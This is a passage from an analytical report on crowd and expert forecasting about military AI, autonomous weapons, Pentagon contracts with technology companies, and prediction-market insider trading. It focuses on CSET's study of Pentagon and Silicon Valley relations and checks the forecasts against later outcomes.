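Metaculus has a longer list of questions about autonomous weapons. In May 2025, it asked when a G-20 country would first field a lethal AI weapon that needs no human to approve its attacks. The question can resolve even if the weapon has not killed anyone. The 17 forecasters gave a median of May 2031, with half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037. Here too, much depends on what counts as AI and as lethal, because some navies already have guns that, once switched on, can fire at incoming missiles without a separate order for each shot.

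Another question, Wombat's *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, has a deadline of 2035. Slaughterbots are small drones that hunt people, named after a 2017 film by campaigners against them. The crowd forecast was 68 percent in December 2024, with 53 forecasters, and 80 percent by October 2025. That is strikingly high for a kind of attack that has not yet clearly happened, even on a battlefield. The crowd gave only a 5 percent chance in Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), which covers the years before 2031.

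Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* attracted the most forecasters, 124, and their forecast was 38 percent. By December 2024 the question had closed but not yet been resolved. It may be hard to resolve because an assassin has even less reason than an army to explain how a weapon chose its target.

Two older Metaculus questions do have answers. *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* had a forecast of 17 percent from 15 people, and the society took no position. In 2018, Metaculus users expected about six AI companies to pledge not to build autonomous weapons, and two did.

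| What had to happen | Platform and date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military acknowledges an autonomous lethal drone attack within a year | Foretell, November 2021 | 17% | Voided |
| AI companies pledge not to build autonomous weapons | Metaculus, 2018 | 6.23 companies | 2 companies |
| AI's main professional society takes a position on "killer robots" | Metaculus, early question | 17% | No |
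| Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 38% | Awaiting resolution at that date |
| "Slaughterbots" kill 50 people outside a conflict by 2035 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 80% | Deadline not reached |
| G-20 country fields a fully autonomous lethal weapon | Metaculus, 2025 | May 2031 (median) | No result yet |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon reach a commercial agreement | Polymarket, May 2026 | 13% and 28% for two deadlines | No for an earlier deadline |

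The only questions in the table that have been answered are about public statements or agreements, not the weapons themselves. A crowd could therefore build a good record on this subject by predicting announcements, but that record would be weak evidence that it could predict attacks.

### Programs and contracts

Adoption should be easier to observe than combat because governments announce programs and sign contracts. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) describes a Pentagon plan, announced in August 2023, to field thousands of autonomous uncrewed systems by August 2025. The systems were to be "attritable," meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

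An administrator would have struggled to resolve a question on whether Replicator would meet its target, even though the question seems well designed, because the exact number is secret. The Washington Times (2025) concluded that the program had apparently fielded hundreds of systems by the deadline, not thousands. Officials told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that they had made major progress by delivering hundreds of drones and putting thousands more on contract. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) examined whether selected systems met the needs of American commanders in the Pacific, which is closer to the question of military importance. The evaluation is classified, and the office offers no redacted version.

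The press reports would justify resolving the question as "no" based on the number of systems fielded. If the question had counted systems on contract, the answer might have been "yes". Neither answer would measure how well the drones worked or how much they could do without an operator.

Contracts with AI companies are better documented. In June 2025 the Pentagon's daily list of new contracts included a one-year award to OpenAI worth up to $200 million, with $2 million paid immediately, according to Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. An administrator could have quickly resolved a forecasting question about that award. But the list names only the company that signs the contract. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) notes that OpenAI's work might be hidden when a partner is listed as the main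 contractor, and that its GPT-4 model was already central to a partnership between Microsoft, Palantir and US defense and intelligence agencies. The military could therefore have been using OpenAI's models without a direct contract with the company.

Foretell asked how likely an organized employee protest was within a year at a "big tech" company over its work for the Defense Department, and Page reports a crowd forecast of 25 percent. In 2026 the most serious conflict between the Pentagon and the technology industry involved a company's management rather than its employees. In February, after the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safety restrictions from its usage policy, the Pentagon announced that it would designate the company a supply chain risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it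 out.

Polymarket, a market where people bet cryptocurrency, opened trading on whether Anthropic and the Pentagon would make a deal. For a yes, the rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?*, required a commercial agreement allowing Defense Department employees to use Anthropic's models. An official announcement would count even if the agreement had not yet taken effect. Continued use during the phase-out would not count, and neither would a place on a list of approved suppliers. The result would therefore not necessarily show whether the department was using the models.

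A court ruling could also have caused this question and a closely related one to resolve differently. A final ruling that nullified the designation would be enough for a yes in the market described by Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?*, but the deal market would still require a new or reinstated contract.

By mid-May 2026, one of the three deadlines in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* had passed without a deal, and traders put the chances of a deal by the other two at 13 and 28 percent. These prices deserve limited weight because a few hundred dollars from one confident person might have moved them. Accrue's listing showed $137,000 in total trading but only $359 in the latest 24 hours.

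### What outsiders cannot know

In 2022 a team of pro forecasters from Metaculus estimated how the United States and China might integrate AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons, mostly over five years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) presents their median forecasts and reasoning as a starting point for measuring the risks. This use is sensible because governments are unlikely to publish enough about such systems for anyone to score every forecast.

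Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the forecasts that do resolve. In the last days of 2025, traders on Polymarket thought it unlikely that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of January. American forces captured him in early January. The traders may have read the public evidence well but had no way of knowing that the operation was already being prepared.

Prosecutors allege that one trader, US Army special forces soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke, did know. He had access to the plan from 8 December, according to ClearanceJobs' *Cleared Service Member Accused of Betting on Classified Maduro Operation* (2026). Between 27 December and 2 January he allegedly bought 436,000 contracts that would each pay $1 if Maduro fell by 31 January. He paid $32,538, or about 7.5 cents per contract. His alleged profit, including other bets, was $409,881. Fortune (2026) reports that he also bet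 on American forces entering Venezuela and on Trump invoking war powers, and that he later tried to conceal his activity by deleting his account.

In theory, such a trader improves the forecast, because his buying pushes the price toward the truth. But this trader paid an average of only 7.5 cents. He spent tens of thousands of dollars, but others were willing to sell at low prices, so anyone watching the market for a warning would have seen only a small chance of Maduro's removal. If he had moved the price to 80 cents, the forecast would have been excellent and might have alerted Maduro.

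The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* lists charges including theft of nonpublic government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator for event contracts, sued the soldier in parallel. This was the commission's first insider trading case over event contracts, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026). It was also the first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule", named after a star of *Trading Places*, a film involving a stolen government crop report, to bring charges for misusing government information.

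Van Dyke pleaded not guilty (ABC News, *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*, 2026). His lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that existing criminal law does not prohibit bets on prediction markets (The Yeshiva World, *Army Soldier Says Maduro Raid Wagers Were Not a Crime*, 2026). Prosecutors opposed the request, and the trial was due to begin on 7 December 2026 (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

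In August the Wall Street Journal reported that federal authorities were preparing charges against another service member, suspected of making more than $1 million from bets on American actions against Iran and Venezuela (summarized in NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026)). That month Israel arrested an air force officer over bets on strikes in Iran and Yemen. In a similar case in May, an officer had claimed that the whole air force was gambling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*.

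By May 2026, Polymarket users had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026). The same report describes a firm's analysis of suspected insider accounts that won 98 percent of their bets on the Iran war. If the firm chose the accounts partly because they kept winning, that selection explains some of the high win rate. Even so, a real-money market's record on military events may partly reflect leaked information, which makes it a poor guide to how well volunteers can forecast from public information.

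Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) warns companies that the same legal theories could apply to confidential corporate information. Negotiators at Anthropic or the Pentagon would have known far more about a possible deal than the traders did. On a question like Foretell's, a soldier who knew that an autonomous drone had killed someone would have had little advantage in forecasting an acknowledgement unless he also knew that the Pentagon planned to announce the killing.

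## Using the crowd to settle a disagreement among experts

In 2021, people who worked on defense technology disagreed about whether the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley would get better or worse. The Pentagon wanted commercial technology and the engineers who build it. In 2015 it created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) to help the military adopt commercial products faster, and a year later it added an advisory board under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2018 Google employees protested the company's military work, and headlines described a culture clash.

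CSET used this dispute to try a different kind of crowd forecasting. CSET had decided which trends mattered for the 2025 scenarios, but in his December 2021 study, Page let experts and policymakers, whom he called stakeholders, do most of the choosing and also collected their forecasts. He argued that a crowd forecast on its own, such as a 7 percent chance of conflict in the South China Sea, is hard to use because an official can't tell whether it should make her more or less worried. But if two experts disagree about that chance, the forecast can support one of them.

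### From interviews to 19 metrics

CSET looked for people with informed and conflicting views. The researchers wrote a first list themselves and then used Elicit, an AI research assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, to find similar people. The 19 named participants included current or former staff of the Pentagon, Google, Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three more asked for anonymity, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What is the future of the DoD-Silicon Valley relationship?*

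In the interviews, CSET asked people to imagine that in five years the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. From their answers, CSET identified six factors that might change the relationship. CSET also asked what a better relationship would consist of, and used the answers to identify contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies and the Pentagon's access to technical talent as two outcome measures. It then chose one to four metrics for each factor and outcome measure, 14 for the factors and five for the outcomes. CSET dropped a 20th metric, an index of geopolitical risk, after its methodology changed.

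Seventeen people answered the survey that followed. Ten expected the relationship to improve over the next five years, five expected no change and two expected it to get worse. Page combined the last two groups to compare ten optimists with seven skeptics.

The survey defined Silicon Valley as American technology companies whose business does not depend on Pentagon contracts. It defined a better relationship as one in which these companies and the Pentagon exchanged more information, technology and talent. Page deliberately left both definitions loose, and the big question had no resolution rules.

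For metrics with a history, each expert picked one of five bands, from "much below trend" to "much above trend", instead of entering a number. CSET set the bands by projecting past data forward, as it had for its trend departures, and dividing up the possible outcomes. Page then averaged the midpoints of the bands the experts chose. If one expert chose "on trend", with a midpoint at the 50th percentile of the projection, and another chose "above trend", at the 78th, their average was the 64th percentile. Page converted this average back into dollars or another unit. For yes-or-no questions, the experts gave a probability.

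CSET posted the same metrics on Foretell in August and September 2021. By 4 November, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts. They entered exact figures and, unlike the experts, could revise them.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Two experts may disagree about the relationship between technology companies and the Pentagon because they expect different amounts of Chinese military aggression, even though both think aggression would push the companies toward the Pentagon. Page calls this a forecast disagreement. If they expect the same amount of aggression but disagree about how the companies would react, he calls it a factor disagreement.

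A crowd can help only with a forecast disagreement, in which experts differ about what will happen. Forecasters can estimate how often Japan will scramble fighters against Chinese aircraft, and the official count will later show how accurate the estimate was. No such count can show how those flights changed attitudes in Silicon Valley. Page therefore expected crowd forecasts to be most useful where experts agreed about the effects of events but disagreed about which events would happen.

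On five of the six factors, the experts mostly did agree about effects. The survey asked what an increase in each factor would do to the relationship:

| Factor | Would improve it | Would worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military aggression | 82% | 0% |
| Chinese technology capabilities | 71% | 0% |
| Strength of the US technology sector | 24% | 29% |
| US political polarization | 0% | 65% |
| US distrust of the military and government | 12% | 65% |
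| Silicon Valley protests | 0% | 76% |

The exception was the strength of the technology sector. Richer companies might have more to offer the Pentagon, but they would also need its money less. All four people who thought a stronger sector would help were optimists. That looks like a clear split, but even if the two groups did not really differ, all four would have been among the ten optimists about 9 percent of the time:

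(10 ÷ 17) × (9 ÷ 16) × (8 ÷ 15) × (7 ÷ 14) = 0.09.

Page's own test gave 7 percent, which is also above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Forecasting the companies' revenue could not settle this dispute, because the two sides would draw opposite conclusions from the same figure.

### The three significant differences

The optimists' and skeptics' forecasts differed significantly on three of the 19 metrics, and the crowd forecast was closer to the skeptics' on all three. The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft.

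| Metric | Optimists | Skeptics | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of the five companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual Pentagon contracts with the five companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Lower confidence in the military suggested that the relationship would worsen, since most experts thought distrust would harm it. A low forecast for contracts suggested the same. The revenue forecast suggested neither improvement nor decline, because the experts disagreed about how a stronger technology sector would affect the relationship.

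The crowd was less pessimistic on the other metrics. It put the chance of an employee protest over Pentagon work at 25 percent, well below the optimists' 38 percent and the skeptics' 56 percent. Forecasters also expected more Chinese technological progress than the experts did, and most experts thought such progress would bring the Pentagon and Silicon Valley together. But the forecasters expected more political polarization and less Chinese aggression, both of which counted as bad for the relationship. Page judged the crowd's forecasts unfavorable on three factors, favorable on two and unclear on one. An official who saw only the three significant results would have thought the crowd more pessimistic than it was.

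### Small groups and many comparisons

With only ten optimists and seven skeptics, one or two people can change a result. CSET's August 2021 report on the survey, preserved by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, put the optimists' average for Pentagon contracts at the 76th percentile of the projection and the skeptics' at the 69th. Both averages fall within the "above trend" band, but the projection was so uncertain that the seven-point gap between them came to half a billion dollars a year. If one skeptic had chosen "above trend" instead of "on trend", the skeptics' average would have risen by (78 − 50) ÷ 7 = 4 points, so two such changes would have erased the gap.

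Page also made many comparisons. If the two groups did not differ at all, 19 tests at the 5 percent standard would still produce about one significant result on average, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62 percent.

Luck alone would usually produce fewer than three significant results, but it could still explain some of these. The result for contracts is the most solid, with Page reporting a correlation of 0.7 between the experts' forecasts and their overall expectations. Among 17 people, a correlation that strong would arise by chance roughly once in 500 tries, so it is credible even after 19 comparisons. The correlations for revenue and confidence in the military had a strength of 0.5, which would arise by chance about once in 25 tries.

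Contracts have a different weakness, because the experts named them as a measure of the relationship itself. Someone who expected a better relationship almost had to expect more contracts. The correlation shows that people answered consistently, but it does little to explain why they disagreed.

Chinese military aggression, the factor the experts considered most important, did not explain the disagreement either. The two groups' forecasts showed no consistent pattern. The optimists put the chance that China would seize a Taiwanese-held island or reef in the South China Sea at 13 percent, compared with 21 percent for the other group, although most optimists thought Chinese aggression would help the relationship.

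A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. The groups differed significantly on confidence in the military, but only by 3 percentage points, and the poll that would settle the question, Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024), has a margin of error of 4 points. Their 18-point difference on employee protests was not significant because individual answers ranged from 8 to 95 percent.

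Two of the 17 experts, Catherine Aiken and Igor Mikolic-Torreira, worked at CSET and gave Page feedback on the study. Aiken also co-wrote the August report. In such a small group, it would have been better to rely on outsiders, though these ties don't mean that the two answered unfairly.

### An arbiter with newer information

The crowd had information that the experts lacked, because new data came out after the experts had answered. The data showed that funding for private American technology companies had risen 25 percent in a single quarter, and funding for startups 29 percent. For mid-2024, the crowd predicted annual funding of $239 billion for private companies and $77.5 billion for startups. The experts had predicted $183 billion and $56 billion, respectively. Page acknowledged that the new data had probably influenced the crowd.

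The same problem affects one of the three significant results. Forecasters often cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan as a reason confidence in the military might fall, but the last American troops left two weeks after CSET published the experts' answers. The skeptics may have been better judges of public opinion than the optimists, but the crowd's agreement with them is weak evidence of this if forecasters were reacting to later news. CSET could have shown the experts the new data and the crowd's reasons and asked them to forecast again.

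Crowd forecasts also kept changing after Page took his figures. On the drone question that Foretell later voided, the forecast rose from 17 to 24 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *U.S. distrust of military/government*. Such updates are useful to people who follow the forecasts, but a printed report includes only the forecast from a single day.

Some of what the experts considered critical had no metric. Several mentioned AI regulation, the Pentagon's internal culture and the obstacles facing companies new to defense contracting. If one of these mattered more than the six factors, the optimists and skeptics could have agreed on every metric and still disagreed about the relationship.

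### Page's replies

Page presented the study as a proof of concept and conceded that it could not capture everything that matters. He recommended combining the forecasts with scenario planning and urged caution about differences that were not significant.

He also argued that the exercise could help people who did not trust the crowd. An optimist could ask herself how her view would change if the skeptics were right about contracts. If it would not change, she and the skeptics disagree about something other than contracts. An expert with an unusual forecast could also reconsider it. The experts' estimates of the chance that Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months ranged from 1 to 71 percent, and the crowd's estimate was 15 percent. The expert at 71 percent should probably lower that estimate. If that expert consistently expected more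 Chinese aggression than others did and thought such aggression would help the relationship, Page argued, the expert should also become less optimistic about the relationship.

Finally, a written record makes surprises easier to notice, because people tend to think afterwards that they saw a development coming. The experts had written down their expectations, so Page could show that the jump in technology funding exceeded all of them. This benefit remains even if the crowd is bad at settling the experts' disagreement.

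### Conditional forecasts

To make the method more useful for decisions, Page proposed asking for conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy and if it doesn't. Suppose the Pentagon is considering simpler purchasing rules. If forecasters expect $2 billion in contracts with the rules and $1.5 billion without them, they expect the rules to add $500 million in contracts. People who disagree about the policy could then see whether they also disagree about its results.

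Conditional forecasts could also turn some disagreements about factors into disagreements about forecasts. The experts disagreed about whether a stronger technology sector would help the relationship. CSET could have asked them and the crowd for two forecasts of Pentagon contracts, one if the companies' revenue rose above $2.5 trillion and one if it stayed below.

Only one of the two conditions comes true, so nobody can score the other forecast. The policy also may not be the cause of a difference between the two forecasts. The Pentagon might simplify its rules because technology companies are already eager to work with it. Contracts would then be higher with the new rules even if the rules had no effect. Page also expected a more modest benefit, a record of what decision-makers thought a policy would achieve.

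CSET offered the basic method to other sponsors under the name Issue Campaigns. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* lists the American technology workforce and semiconductor trade policy as possible next subjects.

### The forecasts against outcomes

CSET planned to compare the experts' and the crowd's forecasts with the outcomes, but no such comparison seems to have appeared. The target dates have passed, and there is enough public information to check seven of the 19 metrics. The expert figures are averages of all 17 experts' forecasts, with the optimists' and skeptics' averages in parentheses where Page gives them.

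| Metric | Experts | Crowd, November 2021 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the military, 2024 | 29% (28%, 31%) | 31% | 38% |
| Annual revenue of five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $2.5 trillion ($2.6 trillion, $2.3 trillion) | $2.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Political polarization score, 2024 | 51 (50.7, 51.5) | 55 | 49.5 |
| Japanese air force responses to Chinese aircraft, 2023 | 595 | 599 | 479 |
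| China fires on a vessel in the South China Sea within six months | 24% | 15% | No known case |
| China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature there within six months | 16% (13%, 21%) | 8% | No |
| China attacks Vietnam, India or Taiwan within six months | 9% | 9% | No |

The crowd was closer than the experts' average on four metrics, further away on two and equally close on one. The three Chinese events are weak evidence of skill, since anyone who always predicted peace would have scored best. On all four numerical metrics, the experts and the crowd erred in the same direction, and on three of them both were far from the result, so using the crowd to choose the better forecast can still leave people badly misinformed.

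Confidence in the military is a good example. The metric is the share of people who tell Gallup they have "some" or "very little" confidence, which was 38 percent in June 2024 (27 plus 11). The crowd had expected almost no change from 2021, so its forecast was 7 points too low. The skeptics' forecast was also 7 points too low, and the optimists' was 10 points too low. Forecasters had identified the right danger, since Gallup reported in 2023 that confidence had declined further after the exit from Afghanistan. Among Republicans, it had dropped from 91 to 68 percent in three years. The loss has persisted, and 37 percent gave one of the two low answers in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

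The revenue question used the sum of the latest four quarters. Company filings for the four quarters to June 2024 give about $604 billion for Amazon, $386 billion for Apple, $328 billion for Alphabet, $245 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta (formerly Facebook). The total of $1.71 trillion was far below both groups' forecasts. The crowd's November 2021 forecast was 34 percent too high, but forecasters had corrected most of the error by the time the question closed in August 2022, when they expected $1.94 trillion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021).

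Forecasters had previously made the opposite mistake. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2021), they gave only a 48 percent chance that revenue in the second half of 2021 would exceed $680 billion, which it did. They had also predicted $551 billion for the first half of 2021, although the companies had already earned $631 billion in the second half of 2020. The pandemic boom was stronger than the crowd expected and then faded sooner.

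The experts did much better on polarization, which was measured using the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey in which people rate the parties from 0 to 100. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How politically polarized will U.S. citizens be in 2024?* (2021) defines the score as the difference between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. In 2024, people rated their own party 70.1 on average and the other party 20.6, according to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*. The score was therefore 49.5, while the crowd had predicted a record 55.

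That result depends partly on how people took the survey. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that people interviewed in person rated the other party at 26 on average, while those who filled in the survey themselves rated it 6 to 8 points lower. If both groups rated their own party about the same, the score was around 44 for people interviewed in person and 50 to 52 for those who filled in the survey themselves. The crowd's forecast was too high in both cases.

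The Japanese figure depends on whether "2023" means the calendar year or the fiscal year. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) uses a fiscal year that runs from April to March. Foretell asked an earlier version of the question about fiscal 2020, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Japanese Air Force responses to threats* (2021), so "2023" most likely meant fiscal 2023. Both forecasts were about 25 percent too high.

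A separate crowd made a similar mistake on Metaculus' *How many Japanese Air Force responses to Chinese military threats* (2022), where 46 forecasters predicted 1,247 responses and the question resolved at 1,054. That total probably covers fiscal 2022 (575 responses) and fiscal 2023 (479). Both crowds overestimated the number of Chinese flights, or at least the number Japan responded to.

### What nobody can check

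The most important missing result is the value of Pentagon contracts with the five companies. Foretell took this figure from Bloomberg Government and later lost access to its data. Bloomberg Government also supplied the share of research subcontracts going to Northern California and helped identify which Carnegie Mellon computer science graduates joined companies with Pentagon contracts. An analyst could build substitutes from public records, but the totals would depend on how she grouped subsidiaries, resellers and contract types. The optimists and the skeptics were only half a billion dollars apart, so those choices could determine which side was right.

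Other metrics have similar problems. The technology funding figures came from Crunchbase, a commercial database, and the share of leading AI papers with Pentagon funding came from Dimensions, whose owners kept adding old grants. The comparison of leading Chinese and American AI papers relied partly on Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft retired at the end of 2021. SMIC has stopped breaking down its revenue by chip generation. The experts' forecast of public concern about government use of data depended on the Pew Research Center repeating a 2019 survey question in August 2022, but there is no result for that month.

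Foretell never resolved the drone and protest questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* (2022) lists the protest question as suspended, with a start date ten weeks after its closing date.

The forecasts of DIU transitions, meaning prototypes that lead to large purchases, can be checked only roughly. For 2023, the experts expected 14.8 transitions and the crowd 19.6, later lowered to 17.7. The question was to be resolved from DIU's annual report, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Defense Innovation Unit transitions change* (2021) still lists it as awaiting resolution. DIU's director told the House Armed Services Committee that 62 prototypes had made the transition between June 2016 and September 2023. There were 11 transitions in 2020, and the crowd's last forecasts for 2021, 2022 and 2023 add up to about 47. The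 crowd's total was probably too high, because it would leave only about four transitions for June 2016 through 2019.

The number of transitions is also a limited measure of DIU's work, because one large purchase may matter more than ten small ones. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later recommended that DIU set performance goals and metrics for its current strategy.

### Did the relationship improve?

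The five years covered by the experts' forecasts ended in 2026, and the optimists seem to have been right. In July the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) described growing business between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon and a "remarkable expansion" of the defense technology sector. Part of that expansion falls outside the survey's definition, which excluded companies that depend on Pentagon contracts. But OpenAI, which does not depend on them, won one in 2025. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is evidence against the optimists, although Anthropic was already supplying the military when the dispute began.

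Employee resistance has not stopped the trend. Fortune (2026) reported in May that about a thousand people had signed an open letter to Google's management against military uses of its technology. The letter was the main organized opposition to the company's Pentagon deal, and one person told the magazine that organizing inside the company had become harder.

If the relationship improved, the crowd supported the less accurate side of the larger argument. Yet its forecasts on the two significant metrics that can be checked were as good as the skeptics' and better than the optimists'. Confidence in the military fell further than the skeptics expected, and the companies earned less than either side expected, but the Pentagon and Silicon Valley did more business. Most experts had agreed that distrust of the military would harm the relationship. Either that effect was weak or something outside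 the six factors outweighed it, and better forecasts of the metrics would not have shown which.

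## How accurate the crowds were

A forecast can be far off and still be the best one available. Foretell's crowd overestimated the revenue of the five big technology companies by 34 percent, but the optimists among CSET's experts overestimated it by about half. To judge a crowd, an official has to compare it with what she would otherwise have relied on. The easiest alternative is to assume that past trends will continue. She might also ask experts on the subject, read reports by intelligence analysts with access to secret information, look up another forecasting site or ask an AI system. The evidence is different for each comparison, and little of it comes from questions about military AI.

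### Past trends

After 16 questions about metrics had resolved, CSET compared the Foretell crowd's forecasts with projections of past trends. It measured errors on the same scale as trend departures. The crowd's average error was 0.28, and the projections' was 0.54. CSET called a metric a tie if the two errors differed by less than 0.1. By that rule, the crowd was more accurate on nine metrics, less accurate on two and tied on five.

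| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast | Crowd's error | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | Crowd |
| O-1 visas to Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | Crowd |
| News articles on privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Crowd |
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Crowd |
| Unfavorable American views of China | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Crowd |
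| US-China trade | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Crowd |
| Negative coverage of facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Tie |
| Defense Department AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | Tie |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | Tie |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Funding for private technology companies | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Projection |
| Defense Department AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Crowd |
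| Jobs requiring machine learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Crowd |
| Big technology companies' revenue | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Tie |
| Funding for startups | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Share of computer vision papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Projection |

The projection's error on each metric is the absolute value of the actual departure. CSET's table lists this error as 0.5 for the ratio of AI publications to job postings. That is apparently a misprint for 0.9, because the errors average 0.54 only if this one is 0.9.

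The crowd is still more accurate on average than the projection without the two largest departures, remote jobs and O-1 visas. The average error is then 3.4 ÷ 14 = 0.24 for the crowd and 5.6 ÷ 14 = 0.40 for the projection.

CSET hoped to build a tool that would warn policymakers when something was departing from its trend, and the same table allows a rough test of that. Twelve metrics departed from their trends by at least 0.3, CSET's threshold for counting a departure. The crowd forecast a departure in the right direction for eight of them, and it raised no false alarms on the four metrics that stayed closer to trend. The four departures it missed were all declines. Two were in facial recognition, where forecasters expected company funding and negative news coverage to stay close to their trends, but both fell.

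CSET warned that the sample was small, that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and that forecasters on some questions might have seen data from the period they were predicting. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, the crowd would win at least nine of 11 untied comparisons about 3 percent of the time. Such a result would be fairly strong evidence that the crowd was better if the metrics were independent, but two of them depend on AI publications and the pandemic affected many at once. The two defense results are also uncertain. The crowd's win on AI contracts comes from the forecast that Foretell first announced as its biggest miss, and the grants total probably left out awards that were added to the database later.

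The projection was easy to beat in 2020 because a smoothing formula can't account for a pandemic, while forecasters could use both the historical data and the news. CSET concluded only that trends and a crowd together might be more accurate than trends alone, which seems right. A harder test would have compared the crowd with a single analyst who had the same graph and an hour to read.

### What INFER and RAND published

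INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative published many figures on participation but very few on accuracy, and those few concern their pro forecasters. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reports that 85 pros from 26 countries improved their relative Brier score by 0.447 points during a season with 115 questions. INFER did not specify whether this is a running total or an average per question, but RAND's chart for the following year shows a running total, so a total is more likely. That would be about 0.004 points per question, which is tiny on a scale from 0 to 2, whereas an average of 0.447 would be an enormous improvement.

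RAND reported that its 50 pros beat the crowd consistently throughout 2024. This comparison helps a manager decide whom to pay, but an official can't use it to judge how far to trust the crowd forecast in her report, because one group can beat another when both forecast badly.

INFER also compared its crowd with Cosmic Bazaar's and with participants in a Defense Department seminar, whom it asked about AI and misinformation. It found "striking differences" between its crowd and the seminar participants on the immediate risks of AI but published no scores showing which group was right.

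The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive also gives no overall figure for the crowd's accuracy. Anyone could calculate one from the 298 scored questions, but it would be time-consuming.

The five questions in the next table give a first impression of the crowds' accuracy. They came up in searches of the archive for chips, SMIC and Pentagon AI research, so they are a convenience sample. Each score is the plain Brier score for the final crowd forecast, on the scale from 0 to 2.

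| Question | Probability on the correct answer | Crowd's Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC on the Entity List by 14 October 2020 | 82% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| New controls on five other Chinese chipmakers, 2021 | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | 71% | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Equipment makers' revenue from China, 2021 | 44% | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Pentagon AI research contracts, second half of 2020 | 35% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
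| Average | 59% | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The crowd gave the correct answer the highest probability every time. However, beating equal odds is a low standard, and final forecasts are made when a crowd is at its best. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021), 72 people made 606 forecasts on the 2022 export question, which stayed open until the first day of 2023. By then forecasters could have added up the published trade figures for most of the year. They had to make their final forecasts on the five chipmakers nine months before the year ended, so the score of 0.20 on that question is arguably more impressive.

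### Analysts with secret information

The best-known claim about crowd forecasting is that skilled amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30 percent, although the analysts could read secret reports. David Ignatius of the Washington Post published a version in November 2013. Foretell's organizers used it too. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) told volunteers that superforecasters had "consistently outperformed" analysts with access to classified information.

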